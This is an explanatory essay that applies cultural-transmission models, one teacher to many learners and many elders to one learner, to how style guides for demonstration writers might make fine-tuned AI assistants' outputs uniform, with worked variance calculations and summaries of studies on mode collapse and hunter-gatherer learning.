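# One-to-many and concerted many-to-one transmission as models for style-guided demonstration writing

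## Background: transmission between people and the writing of demonstrations

Cultural transmission is the passing of skills, beliefs and habits from one person to another by teaching or imitation. The population geneticists Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman set out a mathematical theory of it in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), applying the biological concepts of mutation, selection and random drift to traits that people do not inherit genetically. A child gets genes from two parents but can learn a song or a way of answering letters from anyone. Their central idea is that the route a trait takes between people affects how much people differ within a group, how much groups differ from each other, and how fast the trait changes.

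The same idea may apply to training AI assistants, a newer kind of teaching. Companies hire many people to write example answers, give them all the same instructions, and train a language model on their answers. Assistants trained this way tend to give rather uniform answers, and the shared instructions are one possible cause.

### Routes of transmission

Vertical transmission runs from parent to child, horizontal transmission between people of the same generation, and oblique transmission from adults other than the parents. Two other terms describe how many people transmit and receive a trait. In one-to-many transmission, many learners acquire a trait from one source. *Semes and Genes in Africa* (Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino, 2002) gives teachers, leaders, television and the Internet as examples. In concerted many-to-one transmission ("concerted transmission" for short), several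 people apply the same pressure to one learner, as elders do in an initiation. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as oblique transmission.

In 1986 the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza made predictions about four of the routes. Mathez-Stiefel and Vandebroek (2011) summarise them as follows in *Distribution and Transmission of Medicinal Plant Knowledge in the Andean Highlands*.

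| Route | Predicted speed of change | Predicted variation within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Slow | High |
| Horizontal | Can be rapid | Can be high |
| One-to-many | Most rapid | Low |
| Concerted | Very slow | Very low |

In one-to-many transmission, thirty pupils who copy one teacher differ only through copying error, the random difference between what the teacher shows and what each pupil ends up doing. When the teacher adopts something new, all thirty change at once. In concerted many-to-one transmission, many elders teach each learner the same thing, so one elder's mistake or innovation has little effect. Both kinds of transmission keep a group uniform, but the group changes faster under one-to-many transmission, so the speed of change is a useful clue to which kind is at work.

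Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024) give examples of concerted transmission in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*. When a BaYaka man in the Congo Basin boasts or turns aggressive, groups of women mimic him and laugh. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people publicly mock children who do not share. In concerted transmission, the group decides what the learner must adopt and expects compliance, whereas conformist bias is a learner's own tendency to copy the most common variant more often than its frequency alone would warrant. Hewlett's example of conformist bias is the Aka, among whom 41% of adults said they had learned particular dances and songs by watching and listening to many others. Either mechanism should produce low within-group variance (members differ little from each other) and high between-group variance (group averages differ widely).

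The 1986 predictions were verbal, and formal models do not support all of them. Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation*, modelled small populations in which people are born, copy and die one at a time. As predicted, a single teacher made the population homogeneous, but this sped up long-run change substantially only if the teacher was highly innovative. In their many-to-one model, change was extremely slow, as expected, but once innovations accumulated, people differed from each other more than the verbal theory predicts. Strictly speaking, this is a model of conformist bias and does not include elders putting pressure on anyone.

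People can also be alike for reasons other than transmission. Tamariz and colleagues, who surveyed 1,905 Australian students together with their relatives and friends, point out that people befriend those who already resemble them, and that shared living conditions can make people alike without any copying. Similar causes apply to paid writers. A company selects its writers, often by a test, and those it selects may share a language, a level of schooling and a good deal of reading.

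### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a page, it continues the page. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, because either can follow a question on the web.

To turn this model into an assistant, a company collects demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an example answer for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on these demonstrations in the same way as before. The model predicts the example answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the token the writer used more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, defines SFT this way.

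The next stage, preference training, rewards answers that people or models judged better than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements and then scores the assistant's attempts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers without a second model. Some developers add a last stage that scores answers by a fixed rule, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

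InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in 2022, is a well-documented early case with human writers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors' demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, an average of about 325 per contractor. Contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model answers on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. Because the same team wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and did most of the evaluation, InstructGPT is a poor case for separating the effect of what people wrote from the effect of what they liked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors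 and researchers.

Recent recipes keep this order but often change who writes the demonstrations. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, describes base training, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the SFT stage of the reasoning version used about 2.3 million examples produced by two other language models. Human writers under a style guide are one source of demonstrations among several, and any explanation based on them can cover only the models they helped to train.

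### One prompt, two writers

In an invented example, the prompt is "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What should I do?" Every writer on the project receives a style guide with the line "Start by acknowledging how the user feels, recommend one practical step, and close by offering further help."

One writer submits: "That sounds exhausting. Try a friendly word with your neighbour first. Would you like help planning it?" Another submits: "Sorry you're losing sleep. Most owners respond well to a calm chat. Shall I draft an opening line?"

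The two answers have only the word "a" in common, but their substance is nearly the same. The guide accounts for the sympathy at the start and the offer at the end, but it doesn't mention talking to neighbours, which two sensible people might well have suggested without it. To measure the guide's effect, one would have to give the same prompt to similar writers who had never seen it. Some of them might ask whether the dog is ill, recommend earplugs, or go straight to the local noise rules.

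### Mode collapse and its measures

Mode collapse means that a model's answers to a prompt repeat or resemble each other more than those from a stated baseline, such as the base model or a human population. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with roughly this example of users who ask for a film recommendation several times and get variations on the same few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to different models giving similar answers.

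The findings depend heavily on what a model is compared with. Karouzos and colleagues and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compare each trained version of a model with its own base model, which holds the architecture and the original training text fixed. Zhang and colleagues compare models with people. They wrote the human answers themselves, eight for each of 100 prompts, and because they worked or studied at one university, they regard the variety among these answers as an approximate lower bound on human variety.

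For style guides, a third comparison is between the model and the writers themselves. Suppose the writers were uniform and the model reproduces their answers in exactly the proportions in which they wrote them. The model has then collapsed relative to its base model but not relative to the writers, so we should look for the cause in what happened before training.

The simplest measures of diversity are based only on wording. They count the distinct sequences of one, two or more words across several answers to one prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists related measures, including Self-BLEU, which scores how much each answer overlaps with the others, and compression-based measures, which work because repetitive text compresses well.

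Other measures are meant to capture differences in meaning. A separate language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The score is the average distance between pairs of embeddings, so it is 0 when they are all identical. The two replies about the dog would score as very different on a word count, but their embeddings should be close together.

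The effective number of different answers expresses diversity as a count. Karouzos and colleagues use a version called the Vendi score, computed from embeddings. For sixteen answers, it equals 1 if all are identical and 16 if all are unrelated. Rare answers count less than common ones. If nine answers out of ten are the same and the tenth is unrelated, a plain tally gives two kinds of answer, while the Vendi score is about 1.4. A simpler related measure is the inverse of the collision probability, which is the chance that two independently sampled answers are the same.

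Zhang and colleagues prefer the simple count, based on human judgement. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers according to whether a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, so any single count is fairly noisy. They used this method because the usual automatic measures can reward mere paraphrase or miss differences that matter to a reader.

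Model outputs can stay varied in wording while they become more similar in meaning. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of wording more than tripled between the base model and the final reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning fell by more than half. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, the answers fell into two main clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

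Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the data-science platform Kaggle. After AI assistants arrived, the code became more alike on the surface, but the range of problem-solving approaches did not narrow comparably. For example, by May 2026 the number 42, an old programmers' joke, appeared in 91.9% of the submissions that set a random seed (an arbitrary starting number). Burtch suggests that programmers chose their methods themselves and left minor details to the assistant.

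A style guide mostly prescribes tone and structure, so if guides were the main cause of uniformity, we would expect form to narrow most. If answers converge in meaning while their wording stays varied, advice on tone and structure would not be enough to explain it. Other causes might be worked examples in the guide that carry content along with tone, writers who think alike, or a later stage of training. The measures alone do not settle the question. A word count misses a shared sequence of moves, like the one in the two replies about the dog, and that sequence may make embeddings more similar for reasons that have little to do with the advice given.

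### The hypothesis as a chain

The hypothesis is that a style guide makes a model's outputs less varied by making the people who write its training data write alike. A company issues one guide, and the writers adopt its tone and structure. After reviewers correct or reject some of the answers, the resulting dataset is less varied than the same people would have produced without a guide. SFT fits a model to that dataset, so the model's outputs also vary little. The explanation fails if writers largely ignore the guide or if their answers stay varied despite it. It is also much weaker if training itself narrows the model, since even a varied dataset would then lead to uniform outputs.

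One-to-many transmission fits the step from guide to writers, with a document in the teacher's place. Concerted many-to-one transmission could apply at two points. The first is review, when several reviewers score a writer's drafts against the same criteria and send back whatever falls short. This is fairly close to the initiation, including the expectation that the writer will comply. The second is training, when one model learns from many writers' examples. This resemblance is looser because the writers need not coordinate, and they exert the same pressure only to the extent that their answers agree. Where they disagree, SFT pushes the model towards all of their answers at once.

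Applying the theory this way is an analogy and needs testing. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman had in mind populations whose learners later become teachers. A contractor may leave after a month without having taught anyone, and a model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first demonstration. Still, the analogy yields testable predictions. Writers under one guide should differ less than similar writers without one, and models from companies with different guides should differ from each other. A revised guide should change everyone's writing quickly if writers learn mainly from the guide, and slowly if they learn mainly from reviewers.

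## One teacher and many learners: why a class ends up alike

The prediction that learners with a single source end up alike is based on a short piece of algebra in *Models for cultural inheritance I. Group mean and within group variation* (Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1973). The paper considers traits that vary by degrees, such as the length of a letter. In the model, a learner's value is a weighted average of the mean of the whole group, with weight g, and an individual part, with weight 1 − g. The individual part is what the learner takes from a parent or parents, plus a random deviation that is new in each generation.

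They showed that for any g above zero, the variance within the group (the average squared distance from the group's mean) settles at a finite level, even though every generation adds new deviations. The simplest case is a large group in which everyone learns from one parent. If the variance is V in one generation and the new deviations have variance S, the next generation's variance is (1 − g)²(V + S). With g = 0, the variance grows by S every generation. With g = 0.1, it levels off at about 4.3 times S, and with g = 0.5, at a third of S.

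Without the new deviations, averaging would wipe out differences. *Model 8*, an online tutorial on blending inheritance, simulates 1,000 people who each adopt the average value of several people picked at random from the previous generation. If each learner averages two people, the variance roughly halves every generation, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten generations.

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman called the pull towards the mean the group effect. As Hewlett and colleagues pointed out in 2024, it does not explain how anyone acquires a trait from the group. One possible mechanism is a teacher, to whom everyone gives most weight instead of to the average of everybody. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book compares teachers with parents using transmission matrices, which are tables with a row for each learner, a column for each possible source, and entries showing how much weight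 each learner gives each source. The large weights are spread across many columns when children learn from their parents, but are all in the teacher's column when a class learns from a teacher.

### Variation within a class

In a simplified version of the linear model, T is the teacher's value, bᵢ is the habit that learner i had before the lessons, and eᵢ is that learner's copying error. The weight on the teacher, a, lies between 0 and 1. Learner i then ends up at

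xᵢ = aT + (1 − a)bᵢ + eᵢ

Suppose the trait is the number of sentences in a letter of complaint. The teacher writes 6, and the pupils used to write 12 on average. If a = 0.8 and we ignore copying error, a pupil who used to write 15 ends up at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.8, and one who used to write 9 ends up at 6.6. The gap between them shrinks from 6 sentences to 1.2.

T is the same for the whole class, so it adds nothing to the differences between pupils. Those differences come from what is left of the old habits and from copying error. If the errors are unrelated to the habits,

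variance within the class = (1 − a)² Var(b) + Var(e)

Suppose the old habits have a standard deviation of 3 sentences (a variance of 9) and the copying errors have a standard deviation of half a sentence (a variance of 0.25). With a = 0.8, the variance within the class is 0.04 × 9 + 0.25 = 0.61, so the standard deviation falls from 3 sentences to less than 0.8.

| Weight on the teacher (a) | Variance from old habits | Variance from copying error | Variance within the class |
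|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.76 | 0.25 | 6.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Because the formula squares the weight on old habits, even a moderately influential teacher has a large effect. At a = 0.5, three quarters of the variance from old habits is gone. Above about 0.8, more influence adds little, and only more careful copying would make the class much more alike. Repeating the lesson doesn't remove this limit if pupils make new errors each time. A second round with a = 0.8 reduces the variance from 0.61 to about 0.27, and further rounds leave it at about 0.26.

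### Variation between classes

A class's average is a times the teacher's value, plus (1 − a) times the average old habit, plus the average copying error. In a large class, individual differences in habit and error mostly average out, so if pupils join classes at random and the teachers are independent of each other, the variance between class averages is about a² Var(T).

If the teachers vary as much as the pupils originally did, Var(T) is also 9 and this comes to 0.64 × 9 = 5.76. In classes of 30, the leftover habits and errors add only 0.02. Before the lessons, class averages would have differed only by the chance assignment of pupils to classes, with a variance of 9/30, or 0.3. Teaching has cut the variance within classes from 9 to 0.61 and raised the variance between them from 0.3 to nearly 5.8. About 90% of the variance among pupils is now between classes.

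With a = 1, the variance among the pupils of all the classes together would be 9 + 0.25, slightly more than before, and nearly all of it would be between classes. If one teacher taught every class, the variance among all pupils would be only 0.25, with almost no difference between classes. So the uniformity of a population depends on how many independent teachers it has as well as on how closely pupils copy them.

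Teachers can also make groups drift apart faster than the group effect does. In the 1973 model, separate groups diverge randomly at a rate that depends partly on their size. The average of 25 people's independent deviations has only a twenty-fifth of the variance of one person's deviation. Most individual quirks therefore average out, but a teacher's quirk reaches the whole class at nearly full strength.

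Low variance alone is poor evidence of a teacher. Pupils who never had a teacher would show the same variance of 0.61 if their habits had a variance of 0.36 and random error added 0.25. Changing the teacher's behaviour is more informative. If the teacher writes 10 sentences instead of 6, the average of a new class that starts with the same habits will be 10.4 instead of 7.2, while the variance stays at 0.61. The average of an untaught class would not change. Dividing the 3.2-sentence rise by the teacher's change of 4 recovers the weight of 0.8.

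### Whether one teacher speeds up change

According to the 1986 predictions, one-to-many transmission produces the fastest change. Hewlett and colleagues describe this form of transmission in *Semes and Genes in Africa* as common today but rare in the past. In *Social Learning and Innovation in Hunter-Gatherers*, Hewlett (2016) presents its link with rapid change as a hypothesis.

Whether it holds depends on what "rapid" means. Aoki and colleagues defined the long-run rate of change, R, as the number of innovations per generation that eventually spread to everyone:

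R = N × u × π

Here N is the size of the population, u is the number of innovations each person makes per generation, and π is the fixation probability, the chance that an innovation spreads from one person to everybody. In the baseline model, each newcomer copies a random member of the population. A neutral innovation, one that is neither favoured nor disfavoured, then has a fixation probability of 1/N. R therefore equals u whatever the population size, because a larger population has more innovators but each innovation has a proportionally smaller chance of fixation.

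In their teacher model, every newcomer copies the current teacher. When the teacher dies, a randomly chosen survivor takes over. For a population of 25, about the size of a hunter-gatherer band, a neutral innovation has these chances of reaching everyone:

| Who makes the innovation | Fixation probability |
|---|---|
| Anyone, under random copying | 0.04 |
| The teacher | 0.52 |
| Anyone other than the teacher | 0.02 |

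The teacher's chance is only about a half because teachers die. While the innovating teacher lives, all newcomers adopt the innovation, but older people keep the old variant. By the time the teacher dies, newcomers make up about half the population on average, so the next teacher is roughly as likely to hold the old variant as the new one.

An innovation by anyone other than the teacher rarely spreads, because nobody copies that person. It can spread only if its inventor becomes the teacher before dying, which has a 1 in 26 chance of happening in a population of 25. The inventor then has the teacher's 0.52 chance of success, so the overall chance is 0.52/26, or 0.02.

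A teacher's innovation is therefore 26 times as likely to take over as one from any of the other 24 people. If everyone innovates equally often, the average fixation probability is still (0.52 + 24 × 0.02)/25 = 0.04, the same as under random copying, because the teacher's higher probability is offset by everyone else's lower one.

This is why only an unusually innovative teacher speeds up long-run change. Aoki and colleagues' general formula shows by how much:

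R = [uₜ(N + 1) + uₙ(N − 1)] / 2N

where uₜ is the teacher's innovation rate and uₙ everyone else's. If the teacher innovates twice as often as the others, R is 1.52 times the baseline in a population of 25. Learners who seek out novelty have a far larger effect. When each newcomer looked at four people and took up the innovation if any of them had it, change was 19.6 times as fast as under random copying.

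Whether teachers innovate more than other people is an open question. Aoki and colleagues say that teachers may know more and have more outside contacts, but other people may be readier to experiment. The archaeologist Nicole Pigeot suggested that a single specialist may have taught everyone else to make stone tools at Etiolles, a site in France from late in the last Ice Age. Given this doubt about teachers, Aoki and colleagues argue that even if Pigeot was right, such teaching does not necessarily explain why stone tool styles changed so quickly in that period.

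"Rapid" can also mean that a change spreads quickly once it has started, and in this sense the older view holds up well. In a population of 25, a teacher's innovation that eventually reaches everyone takes about 4 generations to do so, compared with 24 under random copying. With 125 people, the figures are about 6 and 124. Most of those 4 generations are spent waiting for older people to die, since nobody in this model learns twice. A class that keeps taking lessons could change in one round. For a style guide, which a company can rewrite at any time, the time a change takes to spread matters more than the long-run rate.

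### Favoured and disfavoured innovations

In *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, Seki and Ihara (2012) dropped the assumption of neutrality and let the new variant be more or less "viable" than the old one. This can mean that the variant helps or harms the survival of the people who hold it, or that people are more or less likely to keep it up. In their example, a tool with refined decoration works no better than a plain one, and people tend to give up the decoration because it takes a lot of effort.

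They calculated average fixation probabilities for a population of 25, first with innovations that varied in viability but were better on average than the existing variant, and then with innovations that were worse on average.

| Innovations on average | Random copying | One teacher |
|---|---|---|
| More viable than the old variant | 0.225 | 0.057 |
| Less viable than the old variant | 0.0238 | 0.0287 |

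Having one teacher cut the success of the better innovations to about a quarter and raised that of the worse ones by about a fifth. So one-to-many transmission tends to speed up change when most innovations are disfavoured and slow it down when most are favoured. When variants were neutral and people were equally innovative, Seki and Ihara found, like Aoki and colleagues, that one-to-many transmission made no difference.

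A likely reason is that luck matters more when there is only one teacher. Under random copying, a small advantage acts on many people and adds up. With a single teacher, the outcome depends on who happens to become the teacher at a few successions. Consistent with this, both one-teacher figures are closer than the random-copying figures to 0.04, the value for a neutral innovation.

Aoki and colleagues also calculated that a population with one teacher loses variation quickly. They expressed the rate of loss as an effective size, the number of people in an idealised, randomly copying population that would lose variation at the same rate. With one teacher, the effective size is about 2.26 however large the real population is. If nobody innovates, 125 people with one teacher lose about 45% of their variation per generation, compared with about 1.6% under random copying.

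Seki and Ihara suggest that one-to-many transmission might help delicate, laborious traits accumulate and so make a culture more sophisticated. The same calculation applies to laborious habits that add no sophistication, because under one teacher a variant's survival depends less on whether people would keep it up on their own. These models are deliberately extreme, and Aoki and colleagues say their figures are useful only for comparing one mode of transmission with another.

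### Conditions for a uniform class

The low variance in the example depends on every pupil copying the same teacher. If half the class copied the teacher who writes 6 sentences and the other half copied a colleague who writes 10, then with a = 0.8 the difference between the teachers would add 2.56 to the variance. The variance would rise about fivefold, from 0.61 to 3.17, even though each pupil copied as faithfully as before.

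The weight on the teacher must also be high and fairly even across pupils. If the weight a averages 0.8 but varies between pupils with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance within the class rises from 0.61 to 1.06. Most of the increase occurs because the teacher's 6 sentences are far from the pupils' old average of 12, so small differences in compliance noticeably change how many sentences each pupil writes. If the teacher also wrote 12 sentences, the variance would rise only to 0.70. Unless compliance is very even, a teacher who asks for a large change therefore gets a less uniform class than one who asks for roughly what pupils already do.

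Pupils can copy only what the teacher displays. They can see how long a model letter is and how it opens, but perhaps not how the teacher decided which complaint to lead with. For a trait the teacher never shows, *a* is close to zero and the old variation remains. A class can therefore be almost identical in a visible trait and still vary in others, so measuring only the visible trait would be misleading about the rest.

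In a version of Aoki and colleagues' model where learners sometimes fail to pick up a trait, a population with one teacher stayed homogeneous unless copying was poor. So a teacher whose pupils often misunderstand will have a varied class even if they all try to comply.

Finally, the learners in these models do not choose whom to copy, but real learners often do. Hewlett describes the expectation that children, as they grow older, assess other people's knowledge and abilities before deciding whose version to adopt, and lists prestige, skill and success among the qualities that may influence them. The class will still be uniform if they all choose the same person, but it will vary as though it had several teachers if they choose different people. Hewlett also notes that people may adopt a political leader's version by choice or because the leader imposes it. The variance formula is the same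 in both cases, but learners who chose one source can switch to another, so a high weight on one teacher may not last unless it is imposed.

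## Many elders and one learner: agreement, pressure and conformity

Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and two colleagues described concerted transmission in 1982. In their definition, which Hewlett and colleagues quoted in 2024, the pressure on the learner can come from up to the whole group.

Early descriptions of many-to-one transmission were about older people instructing younger ones, but later fieldwork showed that people of any age can join in, including other children. The pressure can last only seconds, as when a child in a hunter-gatherer camp hits another child or refuses to share food and everyone nearby makes sounds of disgust. Initiations can last days, months or years. Hewlett and colleagues also include what the anthropologist William Durham called imposition, in which part of a group or an outside power uses force. They think imposition is rare among mobile hunter-gatherers, who dislike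 telling each other what to do, but they mention governments that force such groups to settle.

### Averaging, pressure and conformity

Suppose ten adults live in a camp where a successful hunter cuts his catch into twelve portions. Six adults give away 4 portions and the other four give away 9. A newcomer who averages what he sees gives away 6, which nobody else does. A newcomer with a conformist bias will probably give away 4, because most adults do. But if all ten adults scold anyone who gives away fewer than 9, the newcomer may well give away 9, even though most adults give away only 4 themselves.

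Averaging and conformist bias describe how a learner uses other people's behavior, whereas in concerted transmission other people put pressure on the learner. For this reason, Hewlett and colleagues call conformist and concerted transmission almost opposites. The camp example shows that people can agree on what to demand without behaving alike, so a survey of the adults' own habits could miss the pressure.

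Conformist bias can make a group uniform even if nobody wants it to be. One conformist rule is to look at three people and copy the majority. If 60% of the population shares a behaviour, a learner using this rule adopts it 64.8% of the time. If each generation copies the previous one this way, the share rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97%. Under unbiased copying, it would stay at 60% on average.

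The evidence that people are conformists in this sense is mixed. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reviews experiments in which children aged three and four went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. Some studies of adults found no conformist bias.

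### How agreement affects variation

To see what agreement among the sources contributes, suppose that there are many villages, each with K elders, and that each elder presses learners to give away a certain number of portions. These demands have a variance of V across all the villages. The correlation between two elders of the same village is r. It is 0 if they agree no more than elders from different villages do, and 1 if they demand exactly the same. If learners give equal weight to every elder in their village, the variance between village averages is

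V[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

which is the same as rV + (1 − r)V/K. The term rV comes from differences between villages, which averaging inside a village cannot remove. The other term comes from disagreement inside the village, and it shrinks as the number of elders grows.

The table uses V = 9 and K = 10. Its last column is for learners who each listen to only two of their village's ten elders, and it includes a copying error with a variance of 0.25.

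| Correlation between elders (r) | Variance among a village's elders | Variance between village averages | Variance among learners who hear two elders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 8.19 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.00 | 0.25 |

If every learner hears all ten elders, learners in the same village differ only by copying error, whether or not the elders agree. Villages differ much from each other only if the elders within each village agree. If they don't, each village's average is close to the general average, so the villages end up nearly alike. The variance between villages is 8.19 at r = 0.9, compared with 0.9 at r = 0.

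In practice learners rarely hear every elder, and when they don't, agreement among the elders also makes the village more uniform. Among learners who hear two elders each, the variance falls from 3.85 to 0.61 as r rises from 0 to 0.9. Even with one elder each, it would be only 1.06 at r = 0.9. When the elders agree, it matters little which of them a learner meets, and at r = 1 the ten elders are equivalent to a single teacher.

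Agreement can also arise from the process itself. Suppose the elders start with r = 0, every learner hears all ten, and ten of these learners become the next elders. The variance among the new elders of a village is only 0.25, while the variance of the village averages is 0.9, so the new correlation is 0.9/1.15, or about 0.78. The new elders agree well within each village, but the villages are still similar, and random copying errors add only about 0.025 per generation to the variance between them. Under these assumptions, elders who agree can preserve large differences between villages but create them only very slowly. Large differences probably have to come from another source, such as an influential founder or a deliberate decision.

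### How often the pressure succeeds

Ten agreeing elders have an advantage over one teacher because a learner who resists one elder may give in to another. For a yes-or-no trait, such as whether a child comes to accept a rule, suppose each elder independently has a 0.3 chance of persuading the learner. All ten fail with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

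Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, give a more general formula:

probability of learning the trait = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

Here n is the number of elders the learner learns from, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and q is the chance that any one elder has the trait. With n = 10 and p = 0.3, the learner acquires the trait 97% of the time if all the elders have it, 80% if half of them do, and 26% if one in ten does.

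The 97% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If 30% of learners give in to anybody and the rest give in to nobody, ten elders will succeed no more often than one. Real learners presumably fall between these two cases, so the benefit of extra elders is probably smaller than the formula implies.

Enquist and colleagues mainly studied whether a trait lasts. If each learner copies one randomly chosen person, and copying succeeds with probability p, the share of people with the trait is multiplied by p every generation. Even with p = 0.9, a trait that everyone has falls to 35% of the population in ten generations. If each learner has n sources, the trait can persist when p × n is greater than 1. Two sources are enough if each succeeds more than half the time, and with ten sources a success rate of about 0.23 keeps the trait at 90% of the population.

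They also simulated groups of 100 people with six equally good ways of doing something. The chance that two people did it the same way (the collision probability) rose quickly with the number of people each learner learned from, and the largest increase was from one to two. They concluded that without biases in copying, a group needs several sources per learner to become substantially uniform.

Each learner in Enquist and colleagues' model has a single source, but the learners do not all share the same one. The model's result therefore does not contradict the finding that one teacher makes a class uniform.

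### Why elders may slow change

Hewlett and colleagues (2024) predict that concerted transmission leads to slow change, uniform groups and difficulty in accepting innovations. Their typical examples are social norms and religion. For conformist bias, their examples are dress and dance, where innovations can catch on easily.

Having many sources does not in itself make innovation difficult. In Enquist and colleagues' formula, elders who lack a new trait have nothing to teach, so one elder in ten who has it can still pass it on to a learner. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the number of people with a rare trait roughly triples each generation. Aoki and colleagues note that this model is effectively the same as their model of novelty-seeking learners, in which change was very fast.

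The prediction of slow change therefore holds only if elders press for the old way. Suppose ten elders have each been demanding 4 portions and one of them starts to demand 9. If the other nine still press for 4, the average demand rises by only half a portion, and a learner who follows the majority won't change at all.

Aoki and colleagues' conformist model shows how strong this second effect can be. In a population of 25 where each newcomer looks at four people and nearly always copies the majority, an innovation has about a 1 in 7 million chance of spreading to everyone, compared with 1 in 25 under random copying. If everyone innovated once per generation, an innovation would spread to everyone about once in 300,000 generations. Aoki and colleagues deliberately made conformity extreme in this model, but they think it supports the archaeologists Lycett and Gowlett's suggestion that many-to-one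 transmission could help explain why Acheulean stone handaxes changed so little.

Conformity also explains why people in this model differ more than expected. Learners mostly refuse traits that the people around them lack, so each innovation stays rare. People carry few traits, and any two people share few of them, although the population as a whole has fewer traits than under random copying. This is weak evidence against the prediction for concerted transmission, because elders usually press for something that most adults in the group already know.

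Slow change also depends on elders changing their minds separately. If all ten meet and agree to demand 9 portions, the next learner will hear 9 from everyone, and change will be as fast as with one teacher. The same applies to reviewers who all take their criteria from one document.

### Whether groups stay different

Groups whose members all behave alike may still drift towards each other if learners everywhere lean towards the same behaviour. Suppose hunters in one village give away 10 portions and those in another give away 4, but people everywhere find 7 more natural, and each generation moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards it. After ten generations the villages give away about 8 and 6. The gap has shrunk from 6 portions to about 2, even if everyone within each village behaves identically.

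For traits that vary by degree, Manning and colleagues argue that conformist bias cannot stop a shared leaning from determining where every group ends up in the long run, because it reduces the spread around a group's average but does not hold the average in place. Without such a leaning, conformity can keep groups different. In the simulations in *Bridging theory and data*, fairly weak conformity did so as long as nobody moved between groups, and stronger conformity did so despite migration. Without conformity, the differences disappeared even when nobody moved.

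Manning and colleagues then added norm reinforcement, meaning that people who follow their group's norms do better than people who don't. For example, among the Turkana of East Africa, men beat their age mates for failing to join dangerous cattle raids. Norm reinforcement also includes rewards and the advantage of being easily recognised as a member. In the model, the people who do best behave in ways that are typical of their own group and unusual in others, and learners are more likely to observe and copy them. In simulations of up to ten groups, the groups moved apart and settled on different values unless the shared leaning was too strong.

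This supports the idea that group pressure keeps groups different, but it does not test whether pressure makes the members of a group alike, because Manning and colleagues held the variance within each group constant by adding noise in every round. They also modelled only behaviours that mark group membership. If a behaviour neither marks membership nor has a practical use, they expect groups to converge on the shared leaning even with reinforcement.

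### What field studies have measured

The early studies of transmission routes hardly measured concerted transmission. The 1982 study surveyed students, their parents and their friends. Tamariz and colleagues report that the survey had 38 questions, and that its estimates came from 203 students whose parents both replied and 98 with replies from two friends. Students resembled their parents most in religion, with a correlation of 0.57, followed by politics at 0.32. Correlations with friends ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. These figures cannot isolate the influence of a wider community. Religious parents often belong to a congregation that teaches the same things they do, so some of the resemblance to parents may come from many people teaching the same beliefs.

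In the 1986 study, Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza asked the Aka how they had learned 50 skills. According to Hewlett, the answers indicated that about 80% of their knowledge came from their parents. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about vertical transmission, but its prediction for concerted transmission was theoretical.

Hewlett and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there are few systematic field studies of group transmission among hunter-gatherers. The usual interviews and observations record who taught whom, one pair at a time, a format poorly suited to recording a crowd's laughter. Their ethnographic examples are good evidence that group pressure exists, but do not measure how much it reduces variation.

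Even when people are clearly alike, it can be hard to tell which mechanism made them so. Aka children hear noises of disapproval when they take too much food. They also carry plates of food to every other household, watch women divide up game, and listen to stories about what happens to people who don't share. Hewlett and colleagues call this mixture of repeated experiences cumulative transmission. They expect it to produce the same pattern as concerted transmission, with low variation within a culture and high variation between cultures, so finding that pattern would not show that pressure had caused it.

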